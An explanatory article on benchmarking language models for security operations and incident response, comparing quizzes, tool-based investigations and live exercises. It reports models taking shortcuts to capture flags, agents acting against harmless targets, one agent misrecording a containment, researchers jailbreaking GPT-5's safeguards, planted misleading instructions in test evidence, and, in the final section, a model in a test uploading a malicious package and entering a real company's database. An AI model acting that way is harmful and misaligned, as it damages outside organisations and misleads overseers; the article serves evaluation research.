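If a program finds two of the three lines that contain the search word and returns no others, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8. DFIR-Metric would not count that search as solved. The benchmark's partial-credit score gives more weight to preparation than to results, which is how GPT-4.1 came first with one working program while Claude came fourth with five.

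All three explanations therefore hold to some degree. The evidence is strongest for tools, because in Ji and colleagues' test, models with better tools solved more than half of the challenges they had previously failed.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap between quiz scores and hands-on scores has almost disappeared on CTF challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of Cybench in CAIBench's 2025 tests. In Anthropic's own tests on 35 of the challenges, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 96% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96.3% of a set of professional-level challenges, given twelve attempts at each, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). These figures cover only hands-on tests, so they can't be used to update the rank correlations with quiz scores.

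The gap is still wide on harder tasks. The same June 2026 digest lists results for the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control network. The best model completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps, even when allowed 100 million tokens.

CTF tests now have the ceiling problem that the quizzes had. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs are close to saturation and recommends tests with active defenders.

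A model can also capture a flag without the skill the challenge is meant to test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined the steps six models took on Cybench and found that, for the median model, only 62% of captured flags came from a genuine exploit and the rest came from shortcuts. Some models may also remember published solutions. In *CTFusion* (2026), telling two models not to use prior knowledge of a challenge reduced their solved challenges from 49 to 35 out of 360. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge. Still, noise and shortcuts in the hands-on scores would weaken their correlation with scores on even an excellent quiz.

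### What a quiz score is good for

A quiz can rule out weak candidates with little effort. On DFIR-Metric, all six models that scored below 87% on the quiz solved at most 33 of the 150 puzzles, while six of the seven that scored above 89% solved at least 35. These cutoffs were chosen after the results were known, so they might not separate another set of models. A quiz can also show which subjects a model knows poorly. For example, a low score on questions about Windows logs is a good reason to investigate further before using the model to analyze those logs.

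The evidence that quiz scores help in choosing among strong models is much weaker, and most of it concerns attacking systems or solving puzzles. Begimher and colleagues, whose own benchmark replays recorded incidents, regard even DFIR-Metric as a test of what models know. In 2025, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by 1.5 points on DFIR-Metric's quiz. GPT-4o solved 46 of the benchmark's puzzles and Claude solved 18, but only Claude wrote any working programs for the disk searches.

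## Investigating recorded incidents with tools: SIABench and SIR-Bench

Most of the hands-on tasks in DFIR-Metric and CAIBench are puzzles, disk searches or attacks. SIABench and SIR-Bench, both from 2026, are closer to a SOC analyst's work because the model has to use security tools to investigate the traces of an incident. Strong models do well on much of this work, but their scores depend heavily on how much each question reveals and on the software that connects the model to its tools.

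### How SIABench works

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, 2026) built SIABench from 25 exercises found on websites that train junior analysts. Each exercise describes an incident and supplies evidence from it, such as a recording of network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory, a malicious document or a server log. Each also has a chain of questions, and there are 229 questions in total.

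The model works through an agent on a Kali Linux computer:

1. The model receives the description, the names of the evidence files, notes on suitable tools and one question.
2. It writes down its reasoning and issues a command, for example to tshark, a program that reads recorded traffic.
3. The agent runs the command, and the model summarises the output, piece by piece if it is long.
4. The model issues another command, answers the question or gives up.
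5. The agent moves on to the next question about the same incident.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marks the answers by comparing them with reference answers. A scenario counts as fully solved only if every answer is correct. The team tested eleven models, seven of which appear here:

| Model | Scenarios fully solved, of 25 | Average share of questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 81.7% |
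| GPT-5 | 5 | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7.0% |

To fully solve a scenario, a model must answer all of its roughly nine questions correctly, so this rule is as strict as exact match. A model that got each of nine questions right 82% of the time, with independent errors, would fully solve 0.82⁹ = 17% of the 25 scenarios, or about four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight, probably because its errors clustered, since one failure can cause others. For example, a model that cannot extract a malicious PDF from the traffic cannot answer later questions about what the PDF does.

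Solutions to all the exercises are online, so the models may have seen them in training. To make memorised answers less useful, the team rewrote the descriptions, removed names and renamed the files. It also tried seven newer exercises, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 37%. Claude still scored higher than GPT-4o, which Jajodia and colleagues take as a sign that memorised answers matter little. But both models scored lower than on the benchmark, as we would expect if they remembered some of the older solutions. The new exercises may also have been harder, since GPT-4o scored 75% on four others.

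Newer models do better on a similar test. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack, from a public competition run by the software company Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. However, 23 of the questions came with findings from earlier questions, the models got hints after wrong answers, and some models could answer many questions without tools.

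### Questions that reveal what to look for

The original questions from the training websites often contain part of the answer. One is "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" In a port scan, someone tries many of a computer's ports (numbered connection points) to find out which are open. An analyst looking at unexplained traffic doesn't yet know whether a scan took place, but the wording of this question reveals that one did.

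The version in SIABench begins "Is there any evidence of port scanning in the network traffic?" and asks for the address only if there is. Jajodia and colleagues show that GPT-4o mini, given the original question, looked for the computers that exchanged the most traffic and named 10.251.96.5, the target of the scan. Given the SIABench version, it reasoned that a scan involves attempts on many ports, counted the connections to each port and correctly named 10.251.96.4.

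Its explanation relied mainly on 6,365 connections, mostly to port 80, but many connections to a single port are not a port scan. The final answer contained only the address, so this weak reasoning did not affect the mark.

Even the new version directs the model to port scanning. And because the team derived it from a question that has an address as its answer, a model could reasonably guess that the first part is true. A list of options would give away still more:

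| Question | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|
| What happened on this network? | Nothing beyond the evidence |
| Is there any evidence of port scanning? If so, from which address? | Which activity to look for |
| Which address ran the port scan? | Also that a scan took place, from one address |
| Which of these four addresses ran the port scan? | Also a short list that contains the answer |

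With four addresses to choose from, the model can count how many ports each one tried and pick the one with the most. A fifth option, "There was no port scan", would leave some doubt about whether a scan happened, but the options would still show the model what to check.

A single word in a question can determine whether a model succeeds. Another original question asks for the full address of the PHP file (a type of web page) that the attacker visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it by searching a copy of the computer's memory for ".php". When the question was reworded to mention only a file, the model searched for addresses of programs and compressed archives, found nothing useful and eventually gave up. If the question had included a list of options, the model could have searched the memory for each address.

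The team also removed numbers from questions, such as the "two" in a question about the attacker's "two IP addresses". On SATA-BENCH, stating how many options were correct raised scores by 21 points, so removing these numbers may matter as much as the other changes. But Jajodia and colleagues do not report scores for the whole benchmark in both wordings, and the two examples show opposite effects, so the overall effect is unknown.

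They concede that the questions still guide the model, but consider this acceptable for a test of junior analysts' skills, since junior analysts often work on specific questions from senior colleagues. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, each question gives one clue from an attack and asks for a related one, which the model has to find in 57 tables of logs. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes giving agents incomplete logs and no account of the attack.

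### When the evidence file is also supplied

SIABench has a separate set of 135 alerts, which the model has to classify as real attacks or false alarms. Each alert comes with a recording of about 10,000 packets of the relevant traffic. GPT-5 classified 98 of the first 100 correctly and 34 of the other 35. Of those 35, 30 are false alarms, so a program that dismissed every alert would get 30 right, the same score as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

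In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) made the model find its own evidence. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, gives an agent one alert and four days of recorded logs to search. They ran GPT-4.1 in five common agent designs, which missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts.

The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing had happened. When none of an agent's searches returned records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attacks. SIABench's alert task largely avoids this problem because somebody has already picked out the relevant traffic. But the two benchmarks used different models and alerts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from having to search.

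### SIR-Bench: the decision and the evidence

Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built SIR-Bench to test whether an agent both classifies an alert correctly and investigates it properly. They began with 129 patterns from anonymised records of real incidents. For each pattern, their software sets up a cloud environment like the original, with storage, user accounts and permissions, and then carries out the attack from a separate account. Amazon's CloudTrail service produces genuine logs of these staged attacks.

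A language model then wrote variations with different names, regions, times and methods of attack. Security engineers rejected about 15% of these. The final set has 794 cases, of which 475 are attacks and 319 are false alarms. A false alarm might involve a partner company's authorised access or a storage folder that someone made public on purpose.

For each case, the engineers listed what a thorough investigation should find and marked which findings were novel. A novel finding must be absent from the alert, provide independent evidence and require a tool. If an alert reports stolen login credentials, for example, a good investigation might discover that the thief used them to enter other accounts, opened particular storage folders and sent data to an outside address.

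Begimher and colleagues report these averages over ten runs of their own agent:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks recognised | 97.1% |
| False alarms dismissed | 73.4% |
| Novel findings per case | 5.67 |
| Expected novel findings that the agent found | 41.9% |

So the agent nearly always recognised an attack but found fewer than half of the new facts the engineers expected. A two-option question ("attack" or "false alarm") would have recorded only its success at recognising attacks. An agent that called everything an attack would also have scored 60% on such questions.

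The benchmark's mix of cases makes the agent look more useful than it might be where attacks are rarer. If one alert in 100 were a real attack, 10,000 alerts would include 100 attacks. At the reported rates, the agent would flag 97 of them and raise about 2,600 false alarms, or about 27 for every attack it flagged.

Some of the figures also conflict. According to the results for the four types of attack, the agent dismissed about 69% of the false alarms, not 73.4%. The 41.9% matches the best of the four types, but the others range from 18% to 36%, and the average weighted by number of attacks is about 34%. The agent also reportedly made at least five novel findings in 68.4% of the attack cases but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible.

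Begimher and colleagues attribute the 18% for malicious files to CloudTrail, which does not record what happens inside a machine. But the engineers had already removed findings that nobody could reasonably expect from the available logs, so the missing logs should not have lowered this percentage much.

Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those analysts worked on different cases and under time pressure, so the agent's higher detection rate doesn't show that it would beat them on the same cases.

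### A judge that assumes nothing happened

An agent can classify an alert correctly without investigating anything. Given an alert about stolen credentials being used, it can answer that the attack is real because someone used stolen credentials. Begimher and colleagues call this alert parroting. It is hard to catch because the repeated statement may be true and sound like a finding, and a language model acting as judge may accept it as evidence.

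Their judge therefore starts from the assumption that no security activity took place and drops it only if the agent's report contains concrete evidence, such as a logged action that the alert did not mention. Repeating the alert does not count as such evidence.

This rule tests agents more strictly when they report an attack than when they dismiss an alert, because a dismissal agrees with the judge's starting point. Checking the answer key would expose a wrong dismissal, but an agent might get credit for a correct dismissal without investigating the alert. That matters because four of the five designs in ALERT-BENCH found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. Tsegai and colleagues argue that dismissals need the stronger evidence, since nobody may look at a dismissed alert again.

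Begimher and colleagues do not report how often their judge rejected an investigation or how often people agreed with it. The 91.3% agreement with human markers is for the separate program that compares findings by their shared words.

### From triage to a written report: CyberThreat-Eval

Multiple-choice questions are rare in an analyst's work, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberThreat-Eval*. They built this benchmark at Microsoft from the work of its threat-intelligence analysts, who read public reports of attacks and write their own for customers. It covers three stages:

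- **Triage:** decide which of 488 articles deserve attention and how urgent each one is.
- **Search:** starting from each of 55 articles, find other web pages that add something new.
- **Drafting:** extract technical traces such as malicious addresses, label the attacker's techniques, and explain who was responsible and how the attack worked.

A threat-intelligence question in CyberSOCEval supplies one report and asks about one point in it. In the ChromeLoader question, for example, the model only has to choose how the attacker first got in. An analyst following Microsoft's process would have to decide whether the report mattered, then look for other accounts of the attack. The analyst would also have to pick the right techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hundreds of attack methods.

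The four models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two versions of OpenAI models with extra security training. All are now old, so their scores provide little evidence of what the best models can do today. They were good at spotting relevant articles but also accepted many irrelevant ones. When GPT-4o read the full articles, it accepted every relevant one, but only 30% of those it accepted were relevant. The published percentages imply that 99 articles were relevant, so GPT-4o would have passed 326 articles to the analysts, 227 of them irrelevant.

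Labelling techniques was harder. At most 35% of any model's labels were correct, and no model found more than 23% of the techniques the experts had listed. Explanations of how an attack worked were much better, with o3-mini averaging 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy. The scores for describing the attacker are less reliable, because o3-mini and the specially trained GPT-4o have almost identical scores on all six measures, which looks like a copying error.

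Even this benchmark includes choices from a fixed list. The model accepts or rejects each article and gives it a priority from 1 to 5. These tasks are realistic because analysts make the same choices and the options do not reveal anything an analyst would have to find or work out. Options that did would make the test unrealistic.

Marking a written report also requires deciding what makes it good. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to score reports for relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 people who write or review reports on security alerts. Their criteria included a clear conclusion, prioritised next steps and the effect on the business. A report could do well on Chen and colleagues' six measures without telling anyone what to do next.

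### What realism costs

| | SIABench | SIR-Bench | CyberThreat-Eval | ALERT-BENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 25 incidents and 135 alerts | 794, from 129 patterns | 488 articles for triage, 55 for search | 1,247 alerts |
| Agreement between automatic marking and people | not reported | 91.3% for matching findings | over 95% for written text | no judge needed |
| Runs | three for two older models | ten | no repeats reported | one per agent design |
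| Cost | not reported | not reported | time and tokens only | $0.016–$0.109 per alert |

Realistic cases take a lot of work to prepare, so there are usually few of them. SIABench's 25 incidents took six months. By the first section's formula, two models would need to differ by about six fully solved incidents before chance became an unlikely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully solved eight and GPT-5 five, which is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better. SIR-Bench has 794 cases, but variations on one pattern resemble each other, so the cases provide less evidence than 794 unrelated incidents would.

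These tests are fairly cheap to run by comparison. At the prices in the table, one pass through ALERT-BENCH costs between $20 and $136. On CyberThreat-Eval, GPT-4o sorted short descriptions of all 488 articles in 12 minutes, while o3-mini took 86 minutes and used about the same number of tokens.

The figure of over 95% agreement between GPT-4o and Microsoft's experts comes from about 100 examples. The team revised the judge's instructions over two rounds of testing, and the paper doesn't say whether the final figure comes from new examples. If it comes from the examples used to revise the instructions, agreement on other texts may be lower.

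Repeated runs of agent benchmarks are rare. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that these benchmarks usually report a single run or an average, which hides how often an agent fails badly. Scores across SIR-Bench's ten runs had standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 4 points about one time in six. This variation is larger than on most large multiple-choice tests, but small enough for useful comparisons.

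Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times each at temperature zero. The models did not always use the same commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could make the rest of an investigation go wrong. Scores were fairly steady overall, but GPT-4o's varied more on the harder tasks.

### The agent's share of the score

The design of the agent can matter as much as the choice of model. SIABench's agent normally gives the model one question at a time. When the models received all the questions at once, GPT-4o's score on network traffic fell from 51% to 30%, and GPT-5's from 88% to 75%. In three of the four categories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering one question at a time beat the newer GPT-5 answering them all at once.

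Without summaries of long outputs, GPT-4o exceeded its context window in 11 of the 25 scenarios. GPT-5, which has a larger window, never exceeded it. GPT-5's scores also changed little when the team removed the instruction to reason before acting, although that instruction had helped the older models a great deal. An agent built for older models may therefore be a poor way to compare newer ones.

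The test also differed slightly between models. GPT-5's safeguards blocked SIABench's questions as policy violations, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around such safeguards. A security team using GPT-5 without a jailbreak might get refusals instead of answers.

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in 51 scenarios based on computer logs. Changing the prompt or log format helped some models and hurt others, and the team advises against ranking models without trying several set-ups. Comparing results from different papers is even harder because, as *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) points out, the tools, number of attempts and budgets often differ too.

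In ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues studied the five common designs, then built an agent in which one part gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges the proposal, and a third makes the final decision. With the same model and search tools, this agent missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40% for the best of the five.

Part of that success may come from an easy pattern in the data. A program that flagged only two kinds of web-server alert would have caught 220 of the 225 attacks, two more than the new agent, with no false alarms. The agent had no such rule, but the team had refined its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. The agent still caught 19 of 20 attacks on a different recording, so the pattern cannot explain all of its success.

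## What acting in a live incident demands

Jajodia et al. and Begimher et al. gave their agents incidents that were already over, so wrong conclusions only lowered their scores. In a live incident the attacker is still at work, and a responder who disconnects the wrong server can halt a business's operations. Responders have to decide what to do before they know everything that happened, and they don't have the authority to make some of those decisions themselves.

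### From the first alert to the final report

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out the current US guidance, the third revision of NIST's SP 800-61. It covers six kinds of work:

1. **Detect.** Monitoring tools filter a huge number of events down to what people can examine, and someone decides whether these amount to an incident.
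2. **Judge severity.** Responders estimate how far the attack has spread, how much harm it could do and how urgent it is.
3. **Contain.** They stop it from spreading, for example by isolating a computer.
4. **Remove.** They delete the malware, disable stolen accounts and fix the weakness that let the attacker in.
5. **Recover.** They check the backups for signs of tampering, restore systems in the right order and confirm that they work.
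6. **Report.** They keep managers informed and notify customers, regulators or the police where necessary.

These activities overlap. Reporting starts early, and a search for infected computers may reveal that the first estimate of severity was far too low. Nelson and colleagues consider the size of an incident one of the hardest things to determine. If responders search only superficially, the attack may continue on computers nobody is watching.

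They call judging the risk and setting priorities "perhaps the most critical decision points". Every strategy has drawbacks. Watching an attacker for longer produces better evidence but gives the attacker time to reach other systems. Shutting down a critical service may need approval from senior management, so a responder also has to know when to ask for it.

### One ransomware case in four formats

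Suppose updater.exe, the malware in the first section's invented record, turns out to be ransomware. At 10:40 the next morning, an alert shows it renaming hundreds of files a minute on a shared drive. Another computer, which has to send payroll by noon, has contacted the same outside address but seems to be working normally. The latest backup finished at 02:00, almost 17 hours after the malware arrived.

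A single-answer question might read "Ransomware on an office computer is encrypting shared files. What should the responder do first?", with these options:

- A. Disconnect the computer from the network.
- B. Switch the computer off.
- C. Restore the files from backup.
- D. Delete updater.exe.

The correct answer would be A. CISA's *Ransomware Response* recommends switching a device off only if it cannot be disconnected, because switching it off destroys evidence in its memory. A model that picks A recognises the standard first step, but the question already makes clear that this is ransomware and that it is time to act.

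The question also leaves out the payroll computer. CISA warns that attackers may be watching for signs of discovery and may respond by spreading the ransomware widely. It therefore recommends isolating systems in a coordinated way and using the phone to coordinate. Disconnecting only the first computer could be a mistake, and we can't tell from the answer A whether the model would make it.

A nine-option question can cover more of the case. "What should the team do in the first hour? Select all that apply":

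- A. Disconnect the computer that is encrypting files.
- B. Switch that computer off at once.
- C. Save a copy of its memory.
- D. Search other computers for updater.exe.
- E. Restore the 02:00 backup without checking it.
- F. Delete updater.exe and close the case.
- G. Phone the person in charge of incidents.
- H. Discuss the plan by company email.
- I. Disconnect the payroll computer.

A, C, D and G are sensible, and B, E, F and H are not. Option I depends on whether the company would rather risk late wages or a wider attack. If the key is A, C, D and G, a model that selects exactly those can tell useful actions from harmful ones, and is unlikely to have chosen them by luck. But the four actions can be done in 24 orders, and all of them earn the same mark, even those in which the model searches every other computer before it disconnects the one that is encrypting files.

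If the model writes a free-form plan instead, it has to think of the actions itself and put them in order. It can also include conditions, such as disconnecting the payroll computer if its manager hasn't answered within five minutes. Someone has to mark plans that may be good in different ways. And a good plan doesn't show that the model would follow it, or cope if the first step failed.

In a live exercise, the alert arrives among many others, the model has tools that change the network, and files keep disappearing while it is deciding what to do. The exercise can show whether the model notices the payroll computer, how long it waits and whom it calls. If the model disconnects that computer and then finds that the connection was harmless, the exercise can also show whether it reconnects the computer in time for payroll.

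| Ability | Single-answer question | Nine options | Free-form plan | Live exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a sensible action | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thinking of it without a list | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ordering the steps | first step only | no | yes | yes |
| Knowing when to call a human | no | only that a call is needed | as an intention | yes |
| Choosing when to act | no | no | as an intention | yes |
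| Noticing the problem unprompted | no | no | no | yes, if nobody announces it |
| Undoing a mistake | no | no | as an intention | yes, if one occurs |

Other quiz questions could ask directly when to call a manager or how to reverse a step. They would test whether the model knows the rule, but not whether it would apply the rule without a prompt. A live exercise is also limited because it covers one attack on one imaginary company, and a model that does well in it may do worse in the next.

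### One decision in five wordings

An AI model's advice on whether to shut down a computer can depend on how the question is asked. Sleeba C and Nath (2026) surveyed AI tools that might help police officers who are first to arrive at a cybercrime in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*. To illustrate the risks, they asked DeepSeek five yes-or-no questions about shutting down a computer that might have ransomware. It advised shutting down three times and against it twice.

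The model advised shutting down when the question included the words "I think my system is infected", but advised against it when the same question omitted "I think". It also answered yes both when asked whether turning the system off was safe and when asked whether doing so was unsafe.

Sleeba C and Nath count advice against an immediate shutdown as correct, because shutting down loses evidence that may include encryption keys. But the five questions are not quite equivalent. In one, ransomware is spreading, which could justify more drastic advice, and none specifies whether the computer can be disconnected. The researchers note that official recommendations conflict. They also print only one answer to each wording, so random variation may explain some of the reversals.

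Still, a quiz with only one of these questions could have marked the model right or wrong depending on which wording its author chose. Asking each question in several wordings and giving credit only for consistent advice would be an easy improvement.

### Whose priorities go in the answer key?

Deason and colleagues gave up some realism in CyberSOCEval to make it repeatable. They hope to add a test of how well models respond to incidents and prioritise threats, but postponed it because the correct order of priorities is partly subjective, and because the test would have to describe a business realistically and completely enough for a model to judge what matters to that business.

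Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing factors such as the importance of a system, the effect on operations and data, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover, but they leave the choice of factors to each organisation. A company with a spare payroll system might disconnect the payroll computer at once, while one without a spare might wait for better evidence.

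A multiple-choice format would hide this disagreement. Someone has to decide whether option I belongs in the answer key, and the program then marks every model by that decision. If half of experienced responders would disconnect the computer and half would not, the test would still mark one half wrong.

The question could state the company's priorities, for example that it would rather pay wages a day late than risk a second infection. Option I would then have a defensible answer, and the test would measure whether a model can apply a given policy. That is useful, but in a real incident a responder may first have to find the policy or the person who can decide. Another approach is to ask several responders and publish how their answers split. That would show where they disagree, but a popular answer isn't necessarily a good one.

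### When doing nothing is cheaper

A live exercise also needs priorities, which can change who wins. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested automated defenders on a simulated network of 37 machines run on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's platform. An attack program ran against the network for two hours at a time. Defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

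Every compromised machine added to a defender's cost, and so did every machine it disabled. Two of the defenders were agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They were not language models. Another followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert. Five people with experience of reading logs also did the task. These are the average costs with simulated staff at work on the network, where lower is better:

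| Defender | Direct attack | Wide-ranging attack |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| No defence | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Agent trained with errors in its alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without such errors | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Against the wide-ranging attack, the agent in the last row limited the attacker's damage about as well as the people did (1,815 against 1,806), so a test that counted only that damage would have rated them about equal. But the agent's own shutdowns and blocks did far more harm than the people's (12,456 against 1,069). Much of the difference came from false alarms, which the people handled far better.

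Doing nothing against the direct attack scored better than every automated defence and about as well as the human defenders. This result depends on the scoring weights, which favoured keeping machines running. By the published averages, the attacker's damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the best agent beat doing nothing. An organisation that fears data theft more than downtime could rank the same defenders differently. The human averages are rough because only two or three people faced each attack, but the gap between the human and automated defenders on the wide-ranging attack is very large.

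Language-model agents seem to face a similar trade-off between security and keeping services running. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested them in attack-and-defence contests. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities across 23 contests, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When a successful defence also had to keep services available and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The figures come from the agents' developer, Alias Robotics, and 23 contests are too few to show that the two sides are equal.

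### Right about the threat, wrong about the action

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested whether language models can tell when to act. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents that began with a phishing email. The models could search logs, isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts while the attacker carried on. Some of the evidence contained planted instructions meant to mislead them.

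Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 33 of its 40 incidents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 18 of its 40. Much of that difference arose because Claude took no containment action in 15 incidents. In the 25 incidents where it did act, it made a mistake in 72%, compared with GPT-5.2's 82.5%.

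No model checked trustworthy evidence about the target before more than 54% of its containment actions. The benchmark's total score does not show this, and GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude partly because the score has no penalty for failing to contain an attack. Both models are now old. The incidents were artificial, and the instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use those tools. Barnes works for Arc Intelligence, an AI company.

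Knowing the answer may also make no difference if another agent controls the response. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent isolated the wrong one of two gateways, the machines staff use to connect from outside. The analyst agent named the right gateway and objected, but the lead refused to change the target. The analyst's final record listed the wrong gateway as contained, although its written account named the right one. The analyst could still have correctly answered a quiz question about which machine was compromised.

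### Evidence from working SOCs

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed independent field evidence. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC and built an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. Over about three months, six other analysts used it on 108 real alerts they chose.

The analysts kept at least part of the agent's draft text in 91% of their final reports, but they agreed with its verdict in 67% of cases and kept its recommended action in 69%. In the other 34 cases they deleted the recommendation and advised no action, though in two of these someone had already dealt with the problem. They never added an action the agent had not proposed.

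Many of the verdicts changed because the analysts had local knowledge. The agent was unsure about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from the internet. University students often set up such tunnels, though one might be alarming on a company network. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have learned it from any of its tools. The correct answer to a quiz question about the same alert would depend on the kind of network.

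These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the analysts saw the draft before they decided. The time saving of 30–50% is a rough figure because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. The agent could only read data, so the study didn't test how well it would contain an attack.

Many practitioners want to keep such limits. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in SOCs. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They worried that relying too much on a model would make them miss real attacks.

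Microsoft reports more encouraging results for its own tool, which sorts emails that users flag as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), analysts with the tool found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But part of the gain came from the tool showing analysts the most likely attacks first, which increases the number they find per minute even if their judgement is no better.

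The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* advises against treating an earlier Microsoft trial as equal to peer-reviewed evidence, because the company was evaluating its own product and the trial was unblinded. An independent team would need to repeat the phishing trial too, and even then it would cover only email sorting. None of these field studies let a language model contain a real attack by itself.

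### The safety cost of realistic tests

Giving a model working tools creates a risk for people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. These were attack exercises, but an incident-response test also gives a model tools that could do damage if the network is not properly isolated. A written quiz without tools carries no such risk, because the model can only return an answer.
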